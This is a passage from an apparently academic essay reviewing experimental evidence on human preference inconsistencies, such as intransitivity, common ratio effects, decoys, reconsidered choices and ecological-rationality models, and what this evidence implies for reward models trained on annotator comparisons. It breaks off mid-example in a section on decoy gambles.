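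| | Davis-Stober data | Kalenscher data |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles that broke weak stochastic transitivity | 20.56% | 15.42% |
| Of these, cycles made up only of fast choices | 54.38% | 90.25% |
| Pairs for which the test revealed a preference | 56.67% | 77.00% |
| Possible cycles with every preference revealed | 20.82% | 54.25% |
| Of these, revealed transitivity violations | 19.24% | 13.83% |
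| Apparent violations that the test confirmed | 19.24% | 39.58% |

The figures for fast choices are a rough first look. A pair counts as fast if the person's average time on it was below their median time over all choices. If noise caused the violations, most should include at least one slow choice, but many include none. Without knowing how often consistent sets of choices were also all fast, it is hard to judge how surprising this is. A figure as high as 90 percent suggests that most of the relevant choices in the scanner counted as fast.

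The formal test is better evidence, and it confirms only about a fifth of the apparent violations in one dataset and two fifths in the other. The rest may be noise or real cycles, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound.

I would not go quite that far, because the theorem is about a person's exact probabilities and the data contain at most a few dozen choices per pair. In the paper's example, participant 27 in the scanner study made the three choices in a revealed cycle 65, 90 and 60 percent of the time. The 60 percent is 12 choices out of 20, and someone choosing by coin toss would get 12 or more about a quarter of the time. The procedure treats such proportions as exact probabilities, so some of the confirmed violations could be due to chance.

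Alós-Ferrer and colleagues rule out some other explanations. People violated transitivity no more often under a time limit, or in the second half of a session, when they might be tired. They also cite two 2019 studies which found that neither age nor alcohol made much difference to how often people violated it, though one would expect alcohol to cause more mistakes.

Earlier analyses of the scanner data gave different counts of people whose preferences looked intransitive, depending on the models compared. Brown and colleagues (2015) found that models allowing intransitive preferences best described 7 of the 30 people, while Ranyard and colleagues (2020) found that one such model fitted 14 of them well. A test that doesn't require choosing a model is an improvement, even with the doubts above. In January 2026, EconPapers, a database of economics research, still listed the study as a working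 paper, and nobody seems to have published a reply to it.

### Small trade-offs that don't add up

In the most common cycles in the two datasets, people accept a series of small trade-offs but reject the same trade-off when it comes in one large step. Participant 27 preferred a 41 percent chance of $400 to a 38 percent chance of $425, and that to a 35 percent chance of $450, each time accepting a slightly smaller prize for better odds. But when choosing between the first and last of these gambles, the participant leaned towards the 35 percent chance of $450.

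This can happen if someone compares gambles one feature at a time. Suppose each percentage point of difference in the odds counts for 1, a $25 difference in the prize counts for 2, and a $50 difference counts for 7 because it stands out. Between gambles one step apart, which differ by 3 percentage points and $25, the odds outweigh the prize by 3 to 2. Between gambles two steps apart, the prize outweighs the odds by 7 to 6. The person follows the same rule every time, so none of the choices is a slip.

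Tversky's participants did the opposite, choosing the bigger prize when two gambles differed slightly and the better odds when they differed a lot. Both patterns come from comparing options feature by feature, but no single correction would undo both. A reward model can't represent either pattern because it gives each option one score. An annotator comparing chatbot answers could show the same inconsistency, preferring each slightly longer and more thorough answer to the one before it, but preferring the shortest to the longest.

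Birnbaum points out that models in which people value each option as a whole before comparing them are always transitive. The layout of a question might therefore affect how consistent people are. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication, in which people violated transitivity much less when the display made it easier to take in each option as a whole. Two rules of thumb explained the remaining violations.

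This result makes it harder to say that someone "has" cyclic preferences, since the same person may make fewer cyclic choices on a better-designed screen. That is encouraging for developers, who control how annotators see their options. But a consistent order produced by a layout may not be the order people would want an AI system to use. Whether it is depends partly on what they say when someone points out their inconsistency.

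### The common ratio effect and random error

Transitivity is a weak requirement. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, adds others, and people break them often. One is the independence axiom, which is a different rule from independence of irrelevant alternatives. The best-known evidence against it includes the common ratio effect, as in this pair of choices:

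- 16 francs for certain, or an 80 percent chance of 21 francs
- a 25 percent chance of 16 francs, or a 20 percent chance of 21 francs

The second choice is the first with all the chances divided by four. This is the same as facing the first choice one time in four and getting nothing otherwise, so under expected utility theory people should choose the same way in both. Most people take the certain 16 francs in the first choice, but many switch to the chance of 21 francs in the second.

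Random error can also make people switch mostly in one direction, so this pattern alone does not rule out the noise explanation. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. Suppose someone truly prefers the safe option and picks it 90 percent of the time in the first choice. If the amount of noise stays the same, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will pick it only 63 percent of the time in the second. She will then switch from safe to risky 33 percent of the time and from risky to safe 6 percent of the time, so about five in six of her switches will go from safe to risky even though her preference never changes.

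In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 people online for valuations instead of choices. Noise of this kind shouldn't bias valuations in either direction, as long as people are equally likely to state too much and too little. The researchers found no evidence of a systematic preference behind the common ratio effect. When they gave the same people the usual choices, they showed how noise produced the effect in people without such a preference.

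In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and two other colleagues returned to the question using response times. They had 115 Zurich students make 18 choices 11 times each. The response-time test revealed a preference in 89 percent of the relevant cases. In the three common ratio problems, 9 to 14 percent of people preferred the risky option when the alternative was certain, and 52 to 65 percent did when it was not. The kind of noise in the example above can pull a person's choices towards 50–50, but it can't turn a real preference for one option into a revealed preference for the other.

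They also tested the related Allais paradox, in which the experimenter removes the same chance of the same prize from both options. The effect was smaller here and appeared in only two of three problems.

The valuations may have shown no effect because people price gambles differently from how they choose between them, as Lichtenstein and Slovic found. If errors in prices lean one way, a test that assumes symmetric errors can miss a real effect. The response-time study gives some evidence that errors are not usually symmetric. If errors in choices were symmetric, every pair should pass the test, but 10.5 percent failed in that study, as did 23 and 43 percent in the two transitivity datasets, though small samples would also cause some failures.

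I think part of the effect is a real preference and noise exaggerates it. The share of each depends on the problem. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, pooled 143 experimental designs and found that the effect varied systematically with the design. For example, it was more likely when the middle prize was close to the highest one. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, who ran the valuation study, have since moved in a similar direction. Their *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026) describes regular departures from expected utility that the leading alternative theories don't predict either.

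These effects may not be people's main form of inconsistency. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, tested all the axioms of expected utility on each participant. For the vast majority, departures from independence were small compared with departures from more basic requirements, such as ranking options transitively or preferring a gamble that is better in every respect. A developer who replaced expected utility with a more flexible theory of risk, but still assumed one consistent ranking, would therefore address only the smaller departures.

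### Lottery anomalies without any risk

People tend to overvalue gambles with a small chance of winning and undervalue those with a large chance. They might pay $4 for a 10 percent chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, but only $19 for a 90 percent chance, which is worth $22.50. Prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice, treats this pattern as part of how people feel about risk. If that is right, an AI system that served people's attitudes to risk would have to take the pattern into account.

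Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, had participants value ordinary lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, the mirror of a 10 percent chance of $25 is 10 percent of $25 for certain, described in an equally complicated way. It is worth exactly $2.50, so any other answer is a mistake. People overvalued and undervalued the mirrors much as they did the lotteries, and those who made the biggest errors with mirrors also had the strongest anomalies with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth.

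If so, the noise reply is right that these answers are mistakes but wrong that they cancel out. A developer could still use the mirrors to measure the bias and correct it.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, reanalysed the data and blamed a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong, and their answers made lotteries and mirrors look alike. These participants were also 5 to 10 times as likely as those in earlier studies to choose options that were worse in every respect. Among the remaining quarter, the anomalies in the mirrors seemed to disappear.

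Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, responds that this result depends on using the median answer. The anomalies in the mirrors still appear in the mean answers, even among participants who made no comprehension errors, and they also appear in statistical tests that assume nothing about the shape of the distribution.

The choice between mean and median matters because answers must fall between $0 and $25, so random errors pull the mean toward the middle. Suppose 80 percent of people correctly value the mirror of a 10 percent chance at $2.50, and the other 20 percent name a random amount between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the overall mean is $4.50. For the mirror of a 90 percent chance, the mean is $20.50 instead of $22.50. The means make it look as if people overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, even though nobody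 has that bias and the median is correct in both cases. The example can't settle the dispute, since Oprea's other tests also find the pattern, but it shows that random errors can produce a systematic error in the average.

Ratings of chatbot answers have the same property. On a scale from 1 to 7, random ratings average 4, so they raise the average scores of bad answers and lower those of good ones. If every answer received the same share of random ratings, the ranking would stay the same. But people probably guess more often when an answer is hard to judge, so an excellent but difficult answer could end up with a lower average than a decent one that is easy to follow.

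## Experiments in which people reconsider their inconsistent choices

Repeating a question shows whether a person's choice is stable, but not whether they would call it a mistake. It could not show this for the two people in Birnbaum's experiment who always chose the gamble that paid less. A more direct method is to show people their choices next to the rule those choices break and ask whether they want to change anything.

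*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews early experiments, which gave conflicting results. In 1969 Tversky showed students that their choices formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the students then endorsed transitivity. MacCrimmon (1968) spent about half an hour discussing the rules of rational choice with business executives, and most of their choices then followed the rules, though later researchers worried that he had steered them. Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave people written arguments for and against the independence axiom, and few changed their choices.

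### Choosing rules before choosing gambles

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by it after understanding the rule and how the choice breaks it. To find these mistakes, they first needed to know which rules people wanted to follow.

In the first stage, 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw six rules illustrated with coloured circles. The circles stood for unknown gambles with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, participants said whether they wanted it to choose for them or preferred to choose for themselves. For example, if they adopted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters might give them A rather than C and pay out the result. Participants also saw the opposite of each rule, such as one that would give them C rather than A.

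In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between gambles. The experimenters had taken most of these choices from studies where people often broke the rules. Adopting a rule did not help participants follow it. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had not adopted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their own choices. For example, a participant might pick a 20 percent chance of $10 over a 40 percent chance of $6 when a decoy, a 20 percent chance of $7, is also available, but pick the 40 percent chance of $6 when the decoy is removed. Participants read on the screen which choice the rule implied, and could then change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Any of these decisions could count for payment.

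| Rule | Adopted it | Conflicts | Changed the choice to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence axiom | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
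| All six | about 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The six opposite rules | about 11% | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Consistency means making the same choice each time the same pair is offered. Dominance means choosing the gamble that gives a better chance of a high prize, whatever amount counts as "high". Branch independence means that if two gambles share an outcome, replacing that outcome with the same new one in both should not change the choice. In the few remaining cases, people made some other combination of changes.

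The overall figure of 47 percent depends heavily on the mix of questions, because dominance supplied two fifths of the conflicts. Giving each rule equal weight raises it to 57 percent. The top three rules in the table are the three that involve no mixing of probabilities. Dominance was the most popular rule, but people were least likely to change a choice that broke it. Many of them may not have understood why their choice broke the rule, even with the explanation in front of them.

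It is unclear why people left over a third of the conflicts alone. Fatigue probably played a part. In a second version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to make their own choice, so they adopted more rules and faced more conflicts. They left 33 percent of their first conflicts alone and 65 percent of their last. Others may have been like Lichtenstein and Slovic's student, who saw that his answers clashed and couldn't say which one was wrong.

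### Which rules survive reanalysis and replication

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reran the original analysis and got the same numbers. They then compared each rule with its opposite, since people who change their choices to fit a silly rule are probably just going along with whatever is on the screen. Only transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives did clearly better than their opposites.

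For some of the other rules, this result is weaker than it sounds. So few people adopted the opposite of consistency that it produced only seven conflicts, far too few for a comparison. The evidence on the independence axiom is much better, because Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested it online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices in 31 percent of conflicts with the axiom and in 31 percent of conflicts with its opposite. Those who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom, whereas those who scored above average did each about equally often. One would expect the reverse if people were changing their choices because they had understood the axiom.

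Bayle and colleagues also cite two recent studies by Humphrey and Kruse, in which people kept breaking the independence axiom after reading the arguments for it. They suggest that people reject the axiom, but also that people fail to see when they are breaking it. The second explanation fits the original data at least as well, since more than 80 percent of the Ohio participants adopted the axiom and they dropped it in only 16 percent of conflicts. A developer would want to treat the two cases differently, because someone who rejects the axiom has a preference worth serving, while someone who fails to notice breaking it has made an error that explanation might fix.

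In the new experiment, Bayle and colleagues recruited 451 Americans online and tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. Participants who had adopted the rule changed an average of 21 percent of the choices that broke it, compared with 7 percent for those who had adopted its opposite. The difference is statistically significant but much smaller than in the original laboratory experiment, where the figures by the same measure were 71 and 17 percent. Many of the online participants probably misunderstood the task, because 51 percent adopted the opposite rule, which would overturn their own choices. Developers who recruit annotators online should expect a revision rate closer to 21 percent than to 71 percent.

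### People who never accepted the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider a choice only if it broke a rule they had adopted. Their figures therefore exclude people who declined to adopt transitivity at the start and then chose in cycles, who would be the clearest cases of deliberate violation.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, had a main sample of 237 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates. They left out the opposite rules, which may have made the real ones look better than they were. They called the rules "choice assistants". Everyone reviewed all their choices, including those that broke no rule. The screens also showed how the two gambles depended on the same random draw, which can give people a reason to break a rule.

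One of their gambles has a 20 percent chance of €30 and a 42 percent chance of €9. Another has the same chance of €30 and a 38 percent chance of €9, so the first dominates it. But whenever the second pays €30, the first pays nothing, whereas when the first pays €30, the second still pays €9. Someone who hates the thought of having just missed €30 might knowingly choose the second.

Fewer people adopted the rules than in Ohio: 83 percent for dominance, 68 for transitivity, 54 for consistency and 40 for branch independence. (Consistency here means treating two gambles with the same odds and prizes alike, even if they depend on the draw differently.) Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as deliberate if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. By this count, 70 percent of the clear cases were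 deliberate. The share fell sharply when they left out people who had not adopted the rule at the start:

| Rule | Deliberate share of clear cases, everyone | Deliberate share, only those who first adopted the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Much of the disagreement with the Ohio study therefore comes from which participants are counted. Even in the right-hand column, though, people deliberately violated transitivity at a higher rate than in the Ohio study, where participants dropped the rule in 5 percent of conflicts.

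The figures for all participants probably exaggerate how many violations are deliberate. People may turn down a choice assistant because they like making their own decisions, or because they expect to follow the rule anyway. If they then break the rule without noticing and click through the review, they count as deliberate violators. In 29 percent of the cases counted as deliberate, people had adopted the rule and then dropped it, which is much better evidence that they meant to break it than never having adopted it, as in the other 71 percent.

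People in Bonn broke a rule at least once in about 380 of the 948 combinations of person and rule. About a fifth of these cases ended up as clear mistakes and a little over two fifths as deliberate violations. The rest fit neither description, for instance because people said they still wanted to follow the rule but still broke it.

Herweg and colleagues also gave 112 other people the same gambles with the prizes listed in order of size and no mention of the shared draw. None of them chose a dominated gamble, whereas 52 percent of the main sample had done so at least once. The plainer screen made the better gamble easier to spot, but it removed the information that someone avoiding regret would need, so we can't tell from this result whether the original choices were mistakes. For the other three rules, the deliberate share stayed between 71 and 87 percent.

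### Whether revisions converge on one ordering

People who resolve a contradiction in their choices may not have discovered what they prefer, since they might pick either answer just to be consistent. Benjamin and colleagues tested this by having people repeat the whole process of choosing and reconsidering.

Researchers asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments and showed the same investments in seven different ways. One screen might show a gamble as two coin flips in a row, and another might show it as four outcomes with a 25 percent chance each. In one such comparison, 25 percent of people chose a particular plan on the first kind of screen and 43 percent chose it on the second. The students then saw pairs of their own answers and said whether the two situations were different enough for different choices to make sense. They could keep both answers,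 change either one or swap both. Students whose choices formed a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, could rank the options or decline to.

After two to four weeks, 237 students repeated the experiment. Over the two sessions, the share of possible contradictions between screens that actually occurred fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent, and the rate of cycles fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. Some contradictions had returned by the start of the second session, so the students had only partly learned to avoid them.

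If students settled every contradiction by tossing a coin, their answers would become consistent within a session but would match their answers from the other session no more often than before. If they worked out what they preferred each time, the two sessions should match more often. Agreement between sessions rose only slightly, from 68.1 percent for first answers to 72.2 percent for reconsidered ones. Most students faced different sums of money in the two sessions, which could reasonably change their answers. Among students who faced the same sums, agreement rose from 72.5 to 77.7 percent.

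The increase in the full sample is too large to be due to chance, so the students were not just choosing at random. But reconsideration removed well over half of the contradictions within a session and less than a fifth of the disagreement between sessions. If slips around a fixed ordering caused both, correcting the slips should have reduced the disagreement between sessions much more. Even when the sums were identical, more than a fifth of the reconsidered choices differed a few weeks later. Some students were probably close to indifferent, and some may have changed their minds. Others seem to have settled on an order that lasted only for the session.

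The students' explanations were also mixed. When they changed an answer, they said 46 percent of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38 percent of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for the rules, but the second could equally mean that the questions helped create the preference.

Reconsideration did not reduce violations of one rule, which requires people to choose the same way between two investments whether or not they have earlier turned down a safe one. Students broke it 13.9 percent of the time at the start and 14.2 percent at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suspected that students were still comparing the investments with the safe one they had rejected, which should make them take more risks. But shifts towards caution were about as common as shifts towards risk. The violations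 may well be deliberate, but nobody has yet found a preference that explains them.

Reconsidering also led the students to make riskier choices on average. When Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model of risk aversion plus random error, they found no clear change in the students' average risk aversion, while the variance of the error fell by about 70 percent. Their explanation is that most of the students were fairly tolerant of risk and that their early errors included many overly cautious choices. If this is right, treating the inconsistencies as noise describes these students well on average, but a developer who took their first answers as their true preferences would have thought them more cautious than they were.

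### The wish to please the experimenter

Telling people that they have contradicted themselves may make them feel they should change something. The opposite rules in the Ohio experiment give a rough measure of this pressure. People who adopted both a rule and its opposite changed their choices to fit the sensible rule in 40 percent of conflicts and to fit the opposite one in 19 percent. Going along with any rule on the screen could therefore account for about half of their revisions.

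As a different check, Benjamin and colleagues asked students, about half the time, to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. The students changed these only 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when the answers conflicted. This shows that being asked to reconsider doesn't by itself make people change their answers. But a student who wanted to please an experimenter by being consistent would also leave matching answers alone, so the check doesn't detect that pressure, which is the kind that matters most. Students explained only about 1 percent of revisions by saying they had guessed what the experimenters wanted, though few people would admit that.

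The greater agreement between sessions a few weeks apart is harder to attribute to a wish to seem consistent, because that wish gives a student no reason to keep one answer rather than the other. This part of the improvement is small, but it is the best evidence in these studies that reconsidering brings people closer to a lasting preference.

### Decoys under time pressure

In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) avoided the problem by never mentioning a rule. People in Grenoble had to buy a fixed amount of petrol as cheaply as possible, and each screen showed offers with a quantity and a total price but no price per litre. Some screens included a decoy, an offer of the same size as one of the others (the target) but more expensive. Participants had 20 seconds and could change their choice at any time. The computer picked one of those seconds at random and paid them according to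 their choice in that second, so they had a reason to choose early and then improve their choice.

In the first experiment, with 111 people, the decoy gave the target a lead of about 25 percentage points within a few seconds. By the end, the lead had almost disappeared, mostly because people had changed their minds. In a second experiment, with 198 people, almost none of them students, the lead fell to about a third of its peak. The payment rule may have inflated the early lead, because anyone who had not chosen yet could be assigned the decoy, and clicking on the target, which was obviously better, was a sensible way to avoid that.

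This supports part of the ecological reply. People seem to use the decoy as a quick guide and drop it when they have time and a reason to calculate. But the decoy's influence lasted when the target and its rival cost the same per litre, because calculating gave people no reason to switch. A shopper loses no money by following the decoy in that case, but a reward model trained on such choices would be misled. If a decoy tilted choices between two equally good chatbot answers to 60–40, the Bradley–Terry model would score one of them 0.4 higher. An annotator paid by the item also has a reason to submit their first choice without reconsidering it.

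The experiment had a right answer, which personal preferences often lack. Someone who switches to cheaper petrol has corrected an arithmetic error. The experiment can't show whether people choosing a laptop or an apartment would abandon the decoy in the same way.

### From money to value judgements

All of these experiments use money, and none tests whether people would correct contradictions in judgements about fairness, honesty or kindness. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that researchers could use their method to study attitudes to fairness.

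People may correct fewer inconsistencies in their value judgments than in their choices between gambles. With gambles, an experimenter can prove that two descriptions are equivalent by adding up the probabilities. Even so, when the students at Cornell kept conflicting answers, their most common explanation (57 percent of the time) was that the situations were different enough to justify them. That defence is much easier to make about values. Suppose an annotator prefers a blunt answer in one conversation and a gentle answer in another. When shown the conflict, she may say that one user needed bluntness and the other needed comfort. She could be right, and an experimenter would have no calculation to prove otherwise.

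People could also correct more of their value judgements because they feel more pressure to be consistent. They may care more about seeming principled on moral questions than about seeming good at gambling. A study would need opposite rules and a second session to distinguish corrections made under this pressure from corrections people make because they agree with the rule.

### What reconsidered choices would give a training method

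If further experiments showed that people regard most of their violations of consistency rules as mistakes, their corrected choices would be a good candidate for what an AI should learn, because people would be saying which version of their preferences they want it to serve. This sets aside the objection that corrected preferences belong to an imaginary agent. The evidence on transitivity and decoys already suggests that people see these violations as mistakes, at least among those who accept the rules.

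Averaging annotators' choices doesn't remove mistakes that most people share, so a developer would have to show annotators their own conflicting choices and record what they change. This would be slower, since the sessions at Cornell took about an hour, and it would have to be repeated because the mistakes partly return.

The resulting data should include the cases that people decline to resolve. When the Cornell students refused to rank options they had chosen in a cycle, they said they didn't know what they preferred 46 percent of the time, and that the options were equally good only 15 percent of the time. A reward model would still rank these options, even though the students have not yet formed a preference for it to learn.

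## Models in which well-adapted decision makers choose inconsistently

Some people in the reconsideration experiments saw that their choices broke a rule and stood by those choices. Several psychologists and biologists think a good decision maker will sometimes do the same. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and Ralph Hertwig use a standard they call ecological rationality, under which a way of deciding is rational if it succeeds in the environment where people use it, even if the resulting choices are inconsistent.

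*How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, contrasts two ways of judging a person's beliefs and choices. Coherence is how well they fit together, and correspondence is how well they fit the world, which researchers can measure by health, wealth or the accuracy of judgements. Someone who is 99 percent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1 percent sure that it does, is coherent. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that it does, and 1 percent sure that it doesn't, is incoherent because the figures add up to more than 100, but would take the medicine. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that a similar denial by South Africa's government led to some 330,000 deaths.

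People who defend inconsistent choices as adaptive can mean different things. They may mean that a person has one steady goal but the best way to serve it changes with the situation. They may mean that she has a steady goal but too little time or brainpower to work out which option serves it best. Or they may judge her choices only by their results, without claiming that she ranks the options at all. A developer would need to look for something different in each case.

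### A forager that avoids starving

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of Transitivity under Fitness Maximization*, worked out the best behaviour for an animal that has to get through the winter. Each period costs it one unit of energy, and finding food brings two, so its reserves rise or fall by one. It starves if they reach zero and can store at most 40. Arkes and colleagues give the figures for its three feeding sites:

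| Site | Chance of finding food | Chance of death from a predator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | none |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose first that the animal can feed only at A or B, now and later. At A its reserves tend neither to rise nor to fall, so a run of bad luck will eventually starve it. If it starts full and always feeds at A, it survives 1,640 periods on average. At B its reserves tend to rise, but only by a tenth of a unit per period, which is too slow to rely on in an emergency. The animal should therefore feed at B even when its reserves are middling, and use A only when it is nearly full. If it switches to A above 38 units, it survives about 74,000 periods on average.

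Now suppose that the sites are A and C. At C the animal gains half a unit per period, five times as much as at B, so it can recover quickly from a shortage. It does best to feed at A, where there are no predators, and go to C only when its reserves fall below about 15. It then survives about 2.7 million periods on average, compared with 100,000 if it always feeds at C. If it followed the same plan with B in place of C, it would typically starve within about 6,000 periods.

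C is better than B because it has more food and is no more dangerous. So at reserves between 15 and 38, the animal picks B over A, C over B, and A over C.

In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues describe the rich, risky site as insurance. The animal isn't using it, but having it available makes the safe site a better choice. If the sites on offer later were unrelated to today's, the insurance would be worthless and the cycle would disappear.

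Arkes and colleagues count the cycle as a genuine violation of transitivity, because the rule does not refer to energy reserves. Fawcett and colleagues point out that the axioms of rational choice apply to one-off choices, which can include choices between whole plans for living. The animal ranks these plans coherently, by how long it can expect to survive under each. Its choices of site form a cycle because each choice belongs to a different plan.

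This matters for a developer because a single goal lies behind the inconsistent choices. A reward model trained only on the animal's choices of site would give all three the same score, as it would for someone who chose at random. A learner also given the animal's reserves, the odds at each site and how long the sites would last could explain every choice by the goal of survival. An annotator's choices may be similar. She might prefer a brief chatbot answer when she can ask a follow-up question and a thorough one when she can't, and her choices would look erratic in a dataset that didn't record whether she could.

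The best choice can also depend on the chooser's state. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, found that adding a poor option changed starlings' choices between two other options when it also changed how well fed the birds were. The effect went away when the experimenters removed the difference in how well fed the birds were.

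An animal's past states can also affect its choices. Fawcett and colleagues review experiments in which birds, insects and fish preferred a food source they had discovered when hungry to one that was equally good, or sometimes better. In simulations, this preference evolves where conditions alternate slowly between rich and poor, because hunger then indicates poor conditions, when choosing well matters most. To infer such an animal's goals, a learner would need to know its history as well as its current state.

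The models prove that a good decision maker can choose in cycles, but not that people's cycles arise this way. Birnbaum's participants chose between gambles on a screen. They were in no danger of running out of anything, and the gambles in one choice didn't predict those in the next. Fawcett and colleagues suggest that laboratory animals may respond as if the options would remain available, and people could do the same. They also warn that such explanations are easy to invent, and ask for ones that make new predictions, such as stronger biases in species whose food supply fluctuates more.

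### Menus that change what an option means

The argument doesn't require starvation. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* illustrates a later study by McNamara, Trimmer and Houston with a developer who renovates one house at a time and always needs two months to find her next project. House A takes two months to renovate and earns £20,000, and house B takes six months and earns £50,000. If those are the only kinds of house on the market, B is better, because it earns £6,250 a month, counting the search, while A earns £5,000.

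Now suppose that half the time there is also a house C, which takes one month and earns £40,000. She takes C whenever she finds it. When she doesn't, she should now choose A, which gives her about £8,600 a month overall, compared with about £8,200 for B. House B would keep her busy while the next C went to somebody else. Her goal is still to earn the most money per month, but someone who compared her choices between A and B in the two markets would see a reversal.

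The economist Amartya Sen gave a social example, which *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes in full. A dinner guest finds one apple left in the basket and politely takes nothing, but she would have taken one if there had been two. Adding an apple switches her choice from nothing to an apple she could have had before, which breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives. Her behaviour isn't odd, though, because taking an apple is rude only when it is the last. Arkes and colleagues add that she follows one rule throughout, which is to leave the last item until everyone has had some, and following this rule makes her choices inconsistent.

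Bossert and Suzumura show how to fit such choices into ordinary theory by adding a list of forbidden picks, each pairing an option with a menu. The guest's list has one entry, which forbids taking the apple when the menu is one apple or nothing. With that entry, a single ordering that ranks an apple above nothing explains both of her choices.

However, a long enough list of forbidden options would explain any pattern of choices, including the coin-flipper's, because an observer could assume that whatever a person left on each menu was forbidden. Bossert and Suzumura place no restrictions on where the norms come from, so the evidence for a norm must come from something other than the choices it is meant to explain. A researcher could ask the guest about the norm, or see whether she takes the last apple when she eats alone.

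Sen (1993) uses cases like this to argue, in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. If he is right, whether choices in a preference dataset count as inconsistent always depends on which differences between situations someone thinks matter.

A menu can also carry information. In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites someone to tea and she accepts. If the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, she would have stayed at home. Suppose tea in an ordinary house is worth 10 to her, staying at home 6, and tea in a house where people take cocaine 0. She should go if she thinks the house is more than 60 percent likely to be ordinary, and the offer of cocaine reduces that chance to zero. Her preferences over these outcomes are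 the same in both cases, but in the second she has learned something about her host.

For the guest, a learner would have to find out which rules of politeness she accepts. For the tea drinker, it would have to find out what she believes and what the menu led her to believe. Both have a preference ordering that a developer could serve once these facts were known, so this version of the ecological reply offers the clearest target of the three. But ordinary comparison data don't record norms or beliefs.

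### A third option as evidence

People with limited time and brainpower can't check all their beliefs and preferences against one another. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances, which makes 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs to compare. At one second a pair, that would take about 156 eight-hour working days. Their estimate is more than six years, which seems to be a mistake. Checking pairs would also miss some inconsistencies. For example, "Ann or Ben has the key", "Ann doesn't have it" and "Ben doesn't have it" are compatible two at a time but not all together. No known method can quickly check a whole network of uncertain beliefs in every case.

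Under resource rationality, a person behaves rationally if she makes the best use of the time, attention and computation she has. Her choices may break the coherence norms even when her goal is coherent, and she might do worse if she tried to obey those norms.

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, apply this idea to decoys. Their decision maker wants the gamble with the highest expected value but can't work it out exactly. She estimates each gamble's value with some random error. She also compares the gambles' features, such as which has the better odds, and sometimes gets these comparisons wrong. She chooses by combining the estimates and comparisons in the best possible way.

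To see why a decoy matters to her, take a simplified case in which she sees only how the gambles rank on each feature, and sees this correctly. Each gamble's chance of winning and prize are drawn at random from 0 to 1. Gamble A has the bigger prize and gamble B the better odds. The larger of two numbers drawn this way averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, so she expects each gamble to be worth 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22, and has no reason to prefer either.

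Then a third gamble, D, arrives. It is worse than A in both respects but has a bigger prize than B. Three random numbers, from largest to smallest, average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so her estimates change:

| Gamble | Odds | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | middle (1/2) | highest (3/4) | 0.375 |
| B | highest (3/4) | lowest (1/4) | 0.188 |
| D | lowest (1/4) | middle (1/2) | 0.125 |

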